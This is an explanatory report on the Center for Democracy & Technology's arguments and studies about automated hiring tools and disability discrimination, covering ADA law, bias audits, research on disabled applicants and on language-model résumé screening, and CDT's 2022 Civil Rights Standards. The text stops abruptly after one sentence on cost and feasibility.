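# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology on Hiring Algorithms and Disability Discrimination

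## Why did CDT argue in 2020 that hiring algorithms can break disability law?

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. Foundations, companies and individual donors fund it. Since 2020 it has argued that automated hiring tools, which are software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants, can exclude disabled people from jobs in ways that US law already forbids.

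CDT first set out the argument at length in December 2020, in *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020), a 24-page paper that the Ford Foundation supported. Lydia X. Z. Brown, Ridhi Shetty and Michelle Richardson wrote it, according to a reviewer's post published the following June under the same title, *Algorithm-Driven Hiring Tools* (2021). They read the websites, manuals and demonstration videos of companies that sell hiring software, including pymetrics, Traitify, Modern Hire and Harver, and compared the companies' claims about their products with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), the main US law against disability discrimination. They did not run an experiment or test the software on applicants.

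### The tools and how vendors train them

The paper covers four kinds of tool. Résumé screeners search applications for particular terms or patterns. Face and voice tools analyze a recorded video interview for facial movement, word choice and tone. Games record right and wrong answers and reaction times, which the vendor turns into scores for things like attention span. Trait tests are online tests of personality or cognitive ability. In Traitify's version, the applicant looks at images and clicks "Me" or "Not Me" for each.

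Vendors typically build these products using data from an employer's existing staff. The employer identifies workers it considers successful, those workers take the test, and the vendor gathers data on their job performance, such as how often they hit sales quotas. Software then looks for test results that correlate with good performance. If the best salespeople tend to score high on optimism, the formula includes optimism, and an applicant's score measures how closely they resemble current employees.

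The process doesn't require anyone to ask whether optimism helps people sell or is just common among the people the firm happened to hire. If the firm has employed few disabled people, the formula will reflect few of them. In April 2021, Brown (2021) summarized the paper in *Statement of Lydia X. Z. Brown* for California's Fair Employment and Housing Council, which writes state rules on job discrimination, and explained how this problem affects résumé screening. Software trained on past hires may reward honor societies, elite schools and leadership posts, which disabled people have often had less chance to reach. It may also penalize employment gaps, which illness and earlier discrimination make more likely.

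### What the ADA requires of a hiring test

The ADA applies to private employers with 15 or more workers, state and local governments, and employment agencies. Its definition of disability covers most conditions that substantially affect seeing, walking, communicating or concentrating. An employer that buys its test from a vendor must still comply, because the ADA also prohibits contractual arrangements that result in disability discrimination.

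CDT first argues that a hiring test's format must be accessible to disabled applicants. If it is not, the employer must provide a reasonable accommodation (a change to the test or the job that gives a disabled person an equal chance) unless it can prove that the change would cause it undue hardship. One pymetrics game shows red and green dots and asks the player to click only the red ones, supposedly to measure impulsivity, attention span and the ability to learn from mistakes. A color-blind applicant may not be able to tell the dots apart, and an applicant who cannot move a mouse cannot click them. The employer then has to assess that person some other way, perhaps through a live interview or written answers. CDT adds in an endnote that the ADA requires employers to administer tests "in the most effective manner," which arguably sets a higher standard than reasonableness.

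Applicants are unlikely to request an accommodation if they do not know they need one. A color-blind applicant will probably notice the problem with a test that uses colored dots, but an autistic applicant recording a video interview may not know that eye contact with the camera affects the score. CDT therefore concludes that employers and vendors must explain in advance how a tool works. This is sensible, but CDT cites no ADA provision that requires such an explanation, so the requirement is better read as an inference from the right to accommodation than as a settled rule.

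An applicant who can take the test may still lose out because of what it measures. The ADA prohibits selection criteria that screen out disabled people, or tend to, individually or as a group, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. CDT reads this to mean that a test must measure something directly relevant to, and necessary for, the job's essential functions, meaning its fundamental rather than marginal duties. Saving the employer time and money does not meet this standard. For example, autistic people generally do worse than non-autistic people on tests that ask applicants to match photographs of faces to emotions. CDT considers this criterion illegal if the job does not call for identifying emotions and the skill makes no difference to performance. Brown made the same point to the California council, saying that a delivery company may test whether applicants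 can drive a truck but should not test their optimism or self-esteem.

Even if the job does involve responding to customers' feelings, the employer still has to consider what the applicant could do with a reasonable accommodation. If an autistic candidate reads customers by means other than their faces, a test that uses still photographs is a poor measure of how that candidate would do the work. Someone with a short memory span may manage well with a calculator or an assistive device. An employer that relies on the score alone won't find this out. CDT sees a basic conflict between the ADA, which requires a judgment about what each person can do with the right support, and automated tests, which appeal to employers because they treat thousands of people alike.

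A separate provision bans medical examinations before a job offer. CDT thinks the ban may cover hiring tests that borrow methods from clinical diagnosis or are conducted by medical professionals. It cites *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, a 2005 federal appeals court decision, and Target's agreement to pay $2.8 million to resolve a discrimination finding by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Brown thinks an employer cannot avoid the ban by including the results of such an examination in an automated score.

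### Why the usual bias check misses disability

By 2020 some vendors were already auditing their tools for bias against women, people of color and other groups. A common test was the four-fifths rule, from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines set out how employers should check a selection method for adverse impact, meaning a substantial disadvantage to a protected group, whether or not the employer intended it. An employer that finds adverse impact generally has to change the method or show that it is valid, meaning that it measures the ability to do the job.

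The employer calculates the share of applicants it selects from each group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. CDT slightly misdescribes the benchmark as the majority group's rate. Agencies generally treat a result below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, but this threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a few people.

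The agencies wrote the four-fifths rule for race, sex and ethnic groups. The Uniform Guidelines expressly exclude employers' disability duties under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, the ADA's predecessor, so a vendor that offers a four-fifths result as reassurance about disability is using the rule outside its stated scope. CDT also argues that the rule cannot be adapted to disability. Disabilities differ so much that a single "disabled" category combines people whom a test does not affect with people whom it shuts out completely. A test can affect two people with the same diagnosis very differently, or the same person differently on different days. Many applicants also understandably choose not to disclose their disability, so auditors lack the data they need.

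In a hypothetical example of how a tool can pass, an employer uses an automated test to choose among 1,000 applicants. Of these, 100 are disabled, including ten who are blind.

| Group (invented figures) | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondisabled | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Disabled, all | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Disabled, blind | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Disabled, not blind | 90 | 45 | 50% |

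The auditor divides 45% by 50% and gets 0.90, well above the threshold, even though the test eliminated every blind applicant. The ratio stays high because the other disabled applicants passed at the same rate as nondisabled applicants.

Looking at blind applicants separately would expose the problem, but only if the employer knew who they were. If three of the ten had disclosed their blindness, the employer would see three rejections on a test that rejects half of everyone. That would happen by chance about one time in eight, too often for an auditor to conclude much from it.

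The ADA does not depend on a ratio in the same way, because its screen-out rule protects individuals as well as groups. Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities*, a commentary on guidance that the EEOC issued later, also concludes that an algorithm can look fair in group statistics while still discriminating unlawfully against one disabled person. As Brown told the council, California's regulations explicitly provide that nobody needs statistical comparisons to show that a criterion screens out a disabled person.

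Brown raised this because the California legislature had considered a bill in its previous session that, in Brown's reading, would have shielded employers from civil rights suits if they validated their tests under the Uniform Guidelines and passed a statistical check. The check covered only groups that made up at least 2% of applicants. The ten blind applicants in the example are 1% of the pool, so the bill would have left them out of the calculation.

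Validation under the Uniform Guidelines does not establish that a hiring tool complies with disability law either. One accepted method is to show that test scores correlate significantly with important elements of job performance, which is close to what a vendor already does when it trains the tool. CDT argues that correlation alone cannot justify a test that disadvantages disabled people. A trait can correlate with good performance across a workforce without predicting how a particular disabled applicant would do the job with an accommodation.

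The case for statistics is a little stronger than CDT sometimes suggests. A tool that selected disabled applicants at half the rate of other applicants would deserve investigation, and comparing the two rates would be an easy way to detect the gap. But an employer can learn very little from a passing result. CDT's advice on this is inconsistent. It urges employers to look at particular disabilities "instead of relying on statistical audits," then says a few lines later that they need qualitative analysis "as well."

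The Uniform Guidelines may soon be rescinded. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. In July, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its regulations. By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC said the step would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. CDT's argument does not depend on the Guidelines, since the screen-out rule is part of the ADA and the Justice Department's opinion concerns Title VII.

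### How much the 2020 evidence could support

CDT's claim in 2020 was about legal risk. The paper rightly hedges with "may" and "can," because CDT had no count of disabled applicants whom these tools had rejected and cited no ruling that an algorithm-driven hiring tool had violated the ADA. Finding out what happens to real test-takers takes a different kind of study, which CDT later attempted in *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024).

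Vendors' public materials are decent evidence of what a product claims to measure, but weaker evidence of how employers use it. CDT found that most vendors' websites did not mention that some people might be unable to take the test, or that employers must offer accommodations, but an employer might offer them anyway. Brown's testimony presents the game with red and green dots as inaccessible to color-blind people. It does not mention that, according to one of CDT's endnotes, pymetrics offered alternative versions of its games for people with color blindness, dyslexia or ADHD. It is fair to criticize the company for having nothing for applicants who could not play at all. But for a color-blind applicant, the legal question becomes whether the employer made the alternative known and treated its results equally, and CDT's paper has no evidence on either point.

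The figures on how widely employers use these tools also need care. CDT reported that 76% of companies with more than 100 employees used personality tests, but that number covers personality tests in general, whether or not an algorithm scores them. CDT's endnote cites a 2017 law review article, which cites a 2015 piece in *Harvard Business Review*. The estimate that 33% of businesses used artificial intelligence came from a 2017 Deloitte survey and referred to "hiring and other HR practices." Brown's testimony later gave it as 33% of businesses using AI-powered hiring tools, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. The most concrete figure comes from a 2019 *Washington Post* article, which reported that more than 100 employers used one vendor's face-analysis product and that it had assessed over a million applicants. Together these numbers show that employers were using the tools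 before 2020, but they don't give a reliable rate for that year or for today.

The paper offers no evidence that hiring software treats disabled applicants worse than people do. Human recruiters also react to eye contact, flat speech and gaps in a résumé. CDT cites an employment rate of about 37% for disabled people against 79% for people without disabilities, but that gap existed long before automated video interviews. The legal argument also applies to tests that don't use software, since a printed personality test that a manager scores by hand would have to meet the same ADA standards.

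Even so, CDT had reasons to single out these tools. A flawed product affects applicants at every employer that buys it, while a prejudiced recruiter affects one firm. Managers know to check a recruiter's record for bias but may not think to check a program's. An applicant who fails an automated game often cannot tell what it measured, and so has little basis for requesting an accommodation or disputing the result. These reasons explain why both the applicant and the employer could miss discrimination when it occurs, but they don't establish how often it does.

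### What CDT advised

CDT organized much of its advice around the Civil Rights Principles for Hiring Assessment Technologies, which it had released in July 2020 with the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and other groups. It added notes on disability.

CDT advises employers and vendors to list the skills that each function of the job requires before building a test, and to measure only those skills. For instance, a sales employer could assess how an applicant would approach driving sales without asking how hopeful the applicant feels about sales. CDT also recommends including disabled people on the development team and telling applicants in plain language how the tool may interpret traits related to disability and how to request an alternative.

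CDT recognized that asking for an alternative to an automated test can reveal a disability. It proposed letting every applicant choose between the test and another route without giving a reason. The employer could also send a set percentage of all applicants down the other route, so that being there would carry no stigma and the employer could check that those candidates were treated equally. This is one of the more practical ideas in the paper, though it gives up some of the speed that employers bought the software for. CDT also accepted that a tool may not be fit to use at all if the employer cannot reduce the risk of harm enough.

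CDT wanted government agencies to use powers they already had. It asked the EEOC to open investigations on its own initiative and to update its guidance to cover hiring tools and disability. EEOC's *The ADA and AI* (2022), published that May, addresses the subject. CDT also asked the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors to extend record-keeping rules to disabled people who apply through these tools. It said governments should hold the hiring software they buy for their own use to EEOC standards. It wanted lawmakers to press employers to audit their tools and disclose their use, and pointed to an Illinois law of January 2020 that requires employers to notify applicants when they will use artificial intelligence to screen them.

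CDT advised disabled applicants to write down which tests an employer required, which features caused difficulty, what help would have removed the barrier and whether the employer offered it. After a rejection, they should ask for an explanation, and turn to a legal aid organization if the employer will not give a clear one. CDT described three situations that might justify a complaint to the EEOC: the employer required a tool the applicant could not use and provided no accommodation; the test screened the applicant out over something unrelated to the job; or the test did not account for what the applicant could have done with an accommodation. The last two are hard for applicants to recognize. Someone who does not know that a camera was tracking eye contact has no particular reason to complain about it, so much of this advice works only where employers have already followed CDT's advice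 on notifying applicants.

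## What has research since shown about disabled applicants and these tools?

In November 2024, CDT published *Screened Out*, a study of what happens when disabled people take these tests. It ran the study with the American Association of People with Disabilities and Coworker.org, a group that supports workplace organizing.

Luria and colleagues recruited 17 disabled people. Eleven did hourly work or were likely to seek it, and six were lawyers or law students. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they each attempted up to eight practice assessments in two sittings of up to two hours, then discussed the experience in an hour-long interview. The assessments came from two websites where job seekers practice for employers' tests, and included two games that imitated pymetrics products. A researcher helped participants find each test but did not help with the instructions, because CDT wanted to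 see whether people could use the sites unaided.

### What the scores show

Nine of the 17 could not finish at least one test because of their disability. Seven more scored below the fifth percentile on at least one.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention game | Say which way the middle of seven objects faces, 85 times at speed | One of seven participants with vision disabilities finished |
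| Arithmetic game | Pop bubbles whose sums match a target before they vanish | Seven of 17 could not finish and nine scored below the 5th percentile; the two with vision disabilities who finished were at the 1st and 3rd |
| Situational judgment | Pick the best and worst of four responses to 18 workplace scenarios | Five of seven participants with cognitive disabilities did not finish or scored in the bottom quartile |
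| Emotion test | Name the emotion in 40 photographs in three minutes | Fifteen finished, with an average score of 31.2 out of 100 |
| Video interview | Record nine answers while software labels facial expressions | Fourteen finished; the software labeled only one of them "happy" at any point |

The results are easiest to interpret for blind and low-vision participants. Most said their screen readers, which turn on-screen text into speech, could not read the tests. One blind participant got through a balloon-inflating game by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks, which few applicants would know how to do. One website's only accommodation was 25% more time, and the other offered none.

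The other scores are harder to interpret because nobody without a disability took the tests. Sixteen people with a wide range of disabilities did very badly on the arithmetic game, perhaps partly because the game is hard. A percentile implies a comparison with other test-takers, but the report does not describe them, and people who use practice sites may be better prepared than most applicants. The average score on the emotion test was 31.2, while random guessing among the eight options would earn about 12.5 if the score is the percentage correct. That average looks poor, but a nondisabled group might also struggle at that pace.

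The video results have the same gap. The software labeled 40% of the recorded answers neutral, 18% angry and 17% surprised. It labeled only one participant happy, for two answers, and labeled that person's other seven answers "disgust." Another participant, whose face was disfigured by a shotgun blast, cannot really smile or frown. These are good reasons to distrust the software, but Luria and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how it would have labeled nondisabled people.

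Some participants cited their own careers as evidence against the tests. A lawyer with a brain injury, who scored in the fourth percentile on one game, pointed out that they take depositions, appear in court and argue motions. This account illustrates CDT's 2020 concern that an individual's low score may not reflect what they can do in the job, though one case can't show that the game fails to predict performance in general.

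Luria and colleagues say they did not intend the findings to generalize to all disabled people. The test-preparation companies have related businesses that sell assessments to employers, but CDT could not confirm that the test-preparation versions match those sold to employers, and it did not know how employers use the scores. Taking up to eight tests may also be more tiring than a real application. But some people dropped out because of the barriers, so the results from the 17 who remained may understate the difficulty.

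### Revealing a disability, and whether the tests can be fixed

Most participants thought it would be very hard to get through the assessments without revealing a disability. An employer could infer it from a request for an accommodation or from the applicant's performance. Several thought their only alternative was to fail that part of the test. One participant described putting most of their mental effort into hiding the disability, which left less for the questions. A few were less worried, and one blind participant preferred to disclose early and avoid employers who would object.

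Applicants in other research describe similar calculations. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of automated interviewers, quotes a participant who asks to spread long interview rounds over several days but presents this as a scheduling problem, so an employer's count of accommodation requests would leave that person out.

Participants in the CDT study disagreed about whether better design could make the tests fair. Some wanted audio instructions, larger text and extra time, and a few liked completing assessments at home when it suited them. Most doubted that employers could remove the bias. Both groups thought employers should explain the tests in advance, use the results only as a supplement and have a person make the decision. CDT adopted these ideas as recommendations and called them harm reduction.

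The study can't settle the disagreement, because many of the tests had basic accessibility faults as well as questionable content. Luria and colleagues suggest repeating it with more accessible versions. That would probably help with the arithmetic game, where the sums could appear as plain text. The emotion test would be harder to fix, because describing each photograph to a blind applicant would either omit the expression or give away the answer.

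Four of the authors returned to the material in *Disqualified by Disability* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2026), presented in April 2026 at CHI, a major academic conference on how people use computers. The paper reports on the same 17 people, so it doesn't add a second set of results. It connects the tests to early twentieth-century personality tests that employers used to reject "maladjusted" workers. It also describes "access labor," the extra work disabled people do to make an inaccessible tool usable, such as the blind participant's simulated clicks.

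### What independent studies add

In *Surveilling Suitability*, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 disabled job seekers about video interviews scored by software. The team, based mostly at the University of Maryland, interviewed 11 of them in focus groups and eight individually. They showed participants a marketing video from HireVue, which sells such interviews, then explained how software measures faces and voices and turns the measurements into scores.

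Participants expected the software to penalize unusual eye contact, tone or speech. They also thought it would treat disabilities differently, and that a speech impairment would probably disadvantage an applicant more than using a wheelchair. Some already masked their disabilities in interviews by rehearsing answers and monitoring their gestures, which they found exhausting.

The more original finding is that applicants lose help and information when no interviewer is present. One participant with brain fog relies on asking the interviewer to clarify questions, which a recorded interview doesn't allow. Others use interviews to judge the employer. A participant with cerebral palsy noticed whether interviewers offered the elevator as well as the stairs, and another watched how they reacted to her guide dog. Applicants lose these opportunities even if the software would score them fairly.

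Only nine of the 19 participants had taken an AI interview, so much of the study records reactions to a description of the technology. Kameswaran and colleagues give good evidence of why disabled applicants distrust these interviews, but they report no scores or hiring outcomes, so they can't show how often the software marks anyone down.

*Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026), a study from the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), included a nondisabled comparison group, which the interview studies lacked. It analyzed survey answers from 362 people who had looked for work in the previous two years, 251 of them disabled. About 42% said an employer had required an automated interview or test, and another 14% were unsure. Disabled and nondisabled candidates reported these requirements at similar rates.

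Respondents who had encountered an assessment answered questions about just one. Ten percent of disabled candidates (14 people) said they had too little time to finish, compared with 5% of nondisabled candidates (three people). Fifteen percent of disabled candidates (21 people) reported other problems, compared with 5% of nondisabled candidates (three people). The percentages imply that about 140 disabled and 60 nondisabled people answered. With groups that small, the difference in how many ran short of time could easily be due to chance. The difference in other problems is more suggestive, though two more complaints from nondisabled people would have raised their figure to about 8%.

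These rates are far lower than the failure rates in *Screened Out*, but the two studies measured different things. CDT gave people a series of assessments, including several timed games. AFB's respondents each described one assessment, and they had most often encountered multiple-choice tests, followed by typing tests and video interviews. AFB's sample was also well educated, with 72% holding at least a bachelor's degree. Its figures are probably a better guide to how often applicants notice a problem, while CDT's show how severe the problem can be with particular tests. Neither study measured how often applicants were unlawfully rejected. Shock and Silverman didn't ask disabled respondents directly whether they had received accommodations.

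Their written answers show that anti-cheating measures can be a barrier, a problem that gets little attention in CDT's study. One blind candidate was told not to have other applications open during a test, so they closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. Another employer wanted a video showing a 270-degree view of the applicant's face. The applicant could not hold a phone or turn their head to the right, and needed a caregiver's help before the interview began.

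### Do automated tools reduce human bias?

Vendors argue that software makes hiring fairer because every applicant gets the same questions and is scored by the same rules, so an interviewer's prejudices have less influence. Luria and colleagues note that developers and employers often cite their own internal studies when they resist regulation. The strongest independent evidence for the vendors' claim comes from experiments with language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and can also be used by employers to rank résumés.

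Early experiments found bias against disabled applicants. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, found that GPT-4 preferred a résumé without disability-related items to versions that included them. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave five small models sets of three candidates who differed only in their answer to a question about disability. All five most often chose the candidate who reported no disability. Refusing to answer did not protect candidates, and GPT-4o-mini chose those who refused even less often than those who disclosed a disability.

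That design forces a model to choose between equally qualified people, so even a slight preference can produce a lopsided result. That result matters in practice only if an employer gives the model applicants' answers about disability, which companies often collect separately from the résumé. Phutane, Jung and colleagues (*ABLEIST*, 2025) examined what six models wrote about candidates in 2,820 hiring scenarios. They found more harmful content about disabled candidates, and existing safety tools missed much of it.

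A much larger experiment produced results more favorable to the software. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, generated résumés for 177 occupations and varied each candidate's stated gender, race and disability status. Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. The 20 models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests and human preferences, selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical nondisabled ones.

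Human employers did considerably worse than the models in earlier field experiments, in which researchers sent out fictitious applications. Disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses in the analysis that Wang and colleagues used as their main benchmark, and 26% fewer in another experiment they cite. The comparison is rough, because the employers decided whether to respond to an application while the models had to choose between two, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

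It also complicates the case for human review, the remedy CDT's participants favored. These figures suggest that applicants who disclose a disability could fare worse if an employer replaces a résumé-ranking model with a recruiter. One participant in the Maryland-led study repeatedly met interviewers who focused on his disability instead of the job. Human review is easier to defend when an applicant can't use the test, since a person can notice the problem and offer an alternative.

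Evidence about race and gender cannot replace evidence about disability. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models for racial bias in résumé screening, found that the direction of the bias reversed across model generations. Wang and colleagues found that instruction tuning increased the models' preference for women and Black candidates but more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. They suggest the training material is partly responsible. In the one model family whose data they could inspect, examples advocating equality for disabled people were 34% less common than examples advocating gender equality and 40% less common than examples advocating racial equality.

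Even this favorable evidence covers only part of what CDT criticized. The résumés included a standard line reporting a disability, but they named no condition and showed no gap in employment. Nobody had to play a game, look into a camera or use a screen reader. An employer may use a model whose output barely changes when a résumé includes the word "disability", but first require a test that a blind applicant cannot open. Asking everyone the same questions in the same format does not help that applicant.

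Wang and colleagues also warn that a biased model could spread the same pattern across many employers, whereas human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of firms. Their results support this more clearly for gender than for disability. Every instruction-tuned model favored women, but the models differed on disability and some favored disabled candidates, so an employer's choice of model matters. A vendor could run this kind of paired test before selling a résumé screener, without asking real applicants to disclose a disability.

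## What would the 2022 Civil Rights Standards require of employers and vendors?

CDT wanted laws to require such testing. In December 2022, it published the *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures*, a model for laws on hiring tests. CDT wrote the Standards with the American Association of People with Disabilities, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the National Women's Law Center, and Upturn, a nonprofit that researches technology and civil rights. Seven other organizations, four of which work on disability, endorsed them. The Standards have no legal force unless a legislature or agency adopts them, though employers and vendors can follow them voluntarily.

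The Standards expand on the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Principles for Hiring Assessment Technologies*, which CDT and 25 other groups signed in 2020. The five principles are nondiscrimination, job-relatedness, notice and explanation, auditing, and oversight and accountability. The signatories already held that statistical audits alone cannot prevent disability discrimination, and that a mere correlation with job performance cannot justify a test that disadvantages a protected group. The Standards add details that the Principles left open, including who would qualify as an auditor, how often audits would take place and what penalties a company would face.

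In his testimony to the EEOC the next month, *Confronting the Threat of Employment Discrimination in the Algorithmic Age* (2023), CDT's senior policy counsel, Matt Scherer, gave another reason for writing the Standards. He said some vendors and their allies were seeking policy changes that would weaken existing protections.

### How one test would fare

Suppose a company wants to use the timed, bubble-popping arithmetic game from *Screened Out* to choose billing clerks. The Standards would apply because a vendor sells the game, software produces the score, and the company uses that score in deciding whom to hire. If the company had built the game itself, the Standards would apply only if it assessed at least 100 workers a year.

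The Standards would also cover tests scored without a computer, such as a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key, but not an interviewer's unscored impression. Covering paper tests fits the ADA, which treats them the same as software.

Before the company buys the game, an independent auditor licensed by the enforcement agency reviews the company's past employment decisions for signs of discrimination. Employers with fewer than 15 full-time equivalent workers can skip this step. The auditor then identifies the billing job's essential functions from evidence such as how clerks spend their time, and checks that the game validly measures the ability to perform them. If clerks do all their sums in a spreadsheet, fast mental arithmetic is probably not an essential function, and the game fails this check.

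The auditor also tests for adverse impact, using at least one measure of statistical significance and one of the size of the gap between groups. The four-fifths rule measures only the size of the gap.

The auditor would also check separately whether the game limits access for disabled people in general or for people with any specific disability. This check is the Standards' main answer to the weakness of statistical audits. In the invented example of the ten rejected blind applicants, an auditor could have found the problem by trying the test with a screen reader, without knowing how many applicants were blind.

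If the auditor finds a barrier, the company has to respond before using the game. It might display the sums as plain text and remove the time limit. If no change removes the barrier, the company can provide an effective accommodation. The auditor can also approve the game as valid and the least discriminatory way to measure the skill.

Even if that last option might let a company keep a test that blind applicants can't use, the company would still have to give them another way to demonstrate the skill. Another provision makes it unlawful to use a test without the alterations or reasonable accommodations that candidates need for a valid assessment.

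The Standards don't require auditors to have disabled people try a test when checking its accessibility. CDT's 2024 study found many barriers this way, including some that an auditor working through a checklist could easily miss. An enforcement agency could add this requirement when it approves auditors' methods.

### What applicants would learn and could ask for

The company's job advertisement would have to link to a short, plain-language notice explaining what the game measures, how it measures it and how that relates to the job. The notice would also have to list accommodations candidates may foreseeably need and include instructions for requesting one, raising a concern or filing a complaint. In 2020, CDT had to rely on the right to accommodation to infer a duty to explain tests, which the Standards would make explicit.

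The Standards aren't entirely consistent about what the notice must include. According to the executive summary, it would also describe potential sources of discrimination found in earlier audits, but the detailed provision requires only a link to the audit summaries, which few applicants are likely to read.

Any applicant could opt out of the automated game and have the company assess them some other way, "on equal footing" with everyone else. Applicants wouldn't have to give a reason, as CDT had suggested in 2020. But the alternative may receive less scrutiny than the game. If a manager simply reads the application and forms an opinion, that process falls outside the Standards' definition of a selection procedure, and the yearly audits don't cover it.

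An applicant whom the game screens out would receive an explanation of the factors behind the result and a chance to correct or add to the information. A person would have to review the response before the company finalized its decision. The company would then have to offer an accommodation, a new evaluation or another test if refusing would create a substantial risk of unlawful discrimination. The Standards set no deadline for this beyond "a reasonable time", which could leave an employer filling a job in a week unsure how long to hold the position open.

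The game would need a new audit at least once a year for each position, even if nothing about it had changed. The company would have to publish a detailed summary of every audit on its website and file it with the enforcement agency. It would also have to keep the data, code and other records that investigators might need for five years or as long as it used the game, whichever was longer.

### Approval, bans and lawsuits

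Because the game is automated, the company would also need preclearance. Before using the game for a position, the company would have to show the enforcement agency that the game was the least discriminatory valid method of measuring the position's essential functions. Approval would not protect the company from a discrimination suit, and the company couldn't use it as evidence in one.

The Standards would ban some methods however well they performed in an audit. The ban covers tests that analyze a candidate's personality, emotional state, facial features or movements, body language, gait, tone of voice, pace of speech, heart rate or breathing. An enforcement agency could add methods to this list but not remove any. Traitify's "Me" or "Not Me" test and video interviews that score facial expressions would be illegal.

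The ban is easy to enforce and spares applicants from having to prove how a particular product affects them. But it has no exception for jobs in which the tested trait matters, so it could prohibit a standardized voice test for radio announcers. A narrower rule could allow such a test if the employer proves that the trait is essential to the work.

The vendor and the employer would share responsibility for the audits, and neither could give up that responsibility by contract. They would also be jointly and severally liable for discrimination, so an applicant who won a lawsuit could collect the full damages from either one, even if the other had no money. A small employer that buys a test would not be liable for the vendor's violations.

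The enforcement agency could seek a fine for each day of unlawful use, as well as a court order to stop it. The provision on daily fines doesn't mention skipping preclearance, so the agency would apparently have to rely on a court order for that violation.

Applicants could sue over discrimination, a missing notice, a failure to accommodate or the use of a banned method. They could recover $500 or their actual damages, whichever was greater, for each violation. Every member of a class action could recover that amount, so 2,000 rejected applicants could receive at least $1 million in total for a single violation. Only the agency could act against a company just for skipping an audit or failing to keep records.

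### Does a correlation make a test valid?

The Standards would require vendors to give theoretical, logical or causal reasons why a measured trait should predict someone's ability to perform the job's essential functions. A correlation between scores and job performance would not be enough alone to establish validity. The Standards cite a résumé screener that identified being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as the two best indicators of performance.

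One of the two reasons Scherer gave the EEOC for the rule is that historical data rarely cover the whole job. For example, software trained on thousands of marketing specialists' résumés may learn which words successful specialists use, but it can't reliably measure interpersonal skills from a résumé.

His other reason is that software may pick up correlations that arise by chance or from who already works at the company. He quoted a hypothetical example from an article he had co-written, in which a company trains a tool on its best current engineers, who are mostly white men. These engineers probably share characteristics that have nothing to do with engineering, and the tool learns to treat them as signs of ability. It then scores women and nonwhite candidates less accurately. Those it does pick from these groups may be the ones most like the current staff rather than the most capable,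 so they are less likely to get the job and keep it.

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) support using correlational evidence. The agencies intended the guidelines to match psychologists' professional standards at the time. A correlational study, which psychologists call criterion-related, generally counts if the probability that its result arose by chance is no more than one in 20.

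This method has the advantage of checking whether the test predicted anything among actual workers. A causal explanation, such as a vendor's claim that lacrosse builds teamwork, can sound convincing and still be wrong. Criterion-related evidence is especially important for tests of personality or intelligence, because the Guidelines don't allow employers to justify these mainly by showing that the test's content resembles the job.

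The Guidelines also require more than a correlation. The performance measure has to reflect important parts of the job, and employers should consider whether supervisors' ratings are biased. An employer that relies on one test related to only one of many duties can expect close review, which partly answers Scherer's first concern.

Scherer argued that the Guidelines don't adequately address software that searches hundreds or thousands of possible predictors. The scale is a problem because, if software checks 200 irrelevant traits against the one-in-20 threshold, about ten will pass by chance on average. But the Guidelines already recommended in 1978 that employers guard against this by using a large sample or cross-validation, which means checking the result on a second group of workers.

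Neither safeguard solves the problem in Scherer's engineering example. If managers give higher ratings to people like themselves, the same bias will probably appear in the second group. A large sample can also make a trivial relationship look important. With 10,000 workers, a correlation of 0.02 passes the threshold but accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. The Guidelines call for close review of weak correlations from large samples, but only when the test has a large adverse impact.

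The Guidelines allow employers to use absenteeism and tardiness as performance measures without a full job analysis if they can show that these measures matter to them. A tool could predict absences accurately and still penalize disabled people who need time off for treatment.

The Standards exclude arriving at a specified time and being able to work all shifts from a job's essential functions, so a punctuality test would not measure an essential function. Many employers would reasonably object. A bus company, for example, needs drivers who arrive on time, even if some could do the job well on a different schedule.

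On balance, requiring an explanation as well as a correlation makes sense for disability, because a validation study will rarely include enough people with a particular condition to show whether the test predicts their performance. An explanation at least gives an applicant or auditor something specific to challenge. But the Standards don't define how strong the explanation has to be, and a weak requirement would mostly reward vendors who write persuasively.

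### Cost and feasibility

The federal government has argued in detail that validation burdens employers too much, although it was criticizing the Uniform Guidelines, not the Standards. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the June opinion that found the Guidelines unconstitutional, counted between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a validity study, depending on the method. It argued that typical employers can't understand these requirements and that the requirements lead to expensive litigation and discourage new ways of hiring.

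The Standards would demand considerably more.

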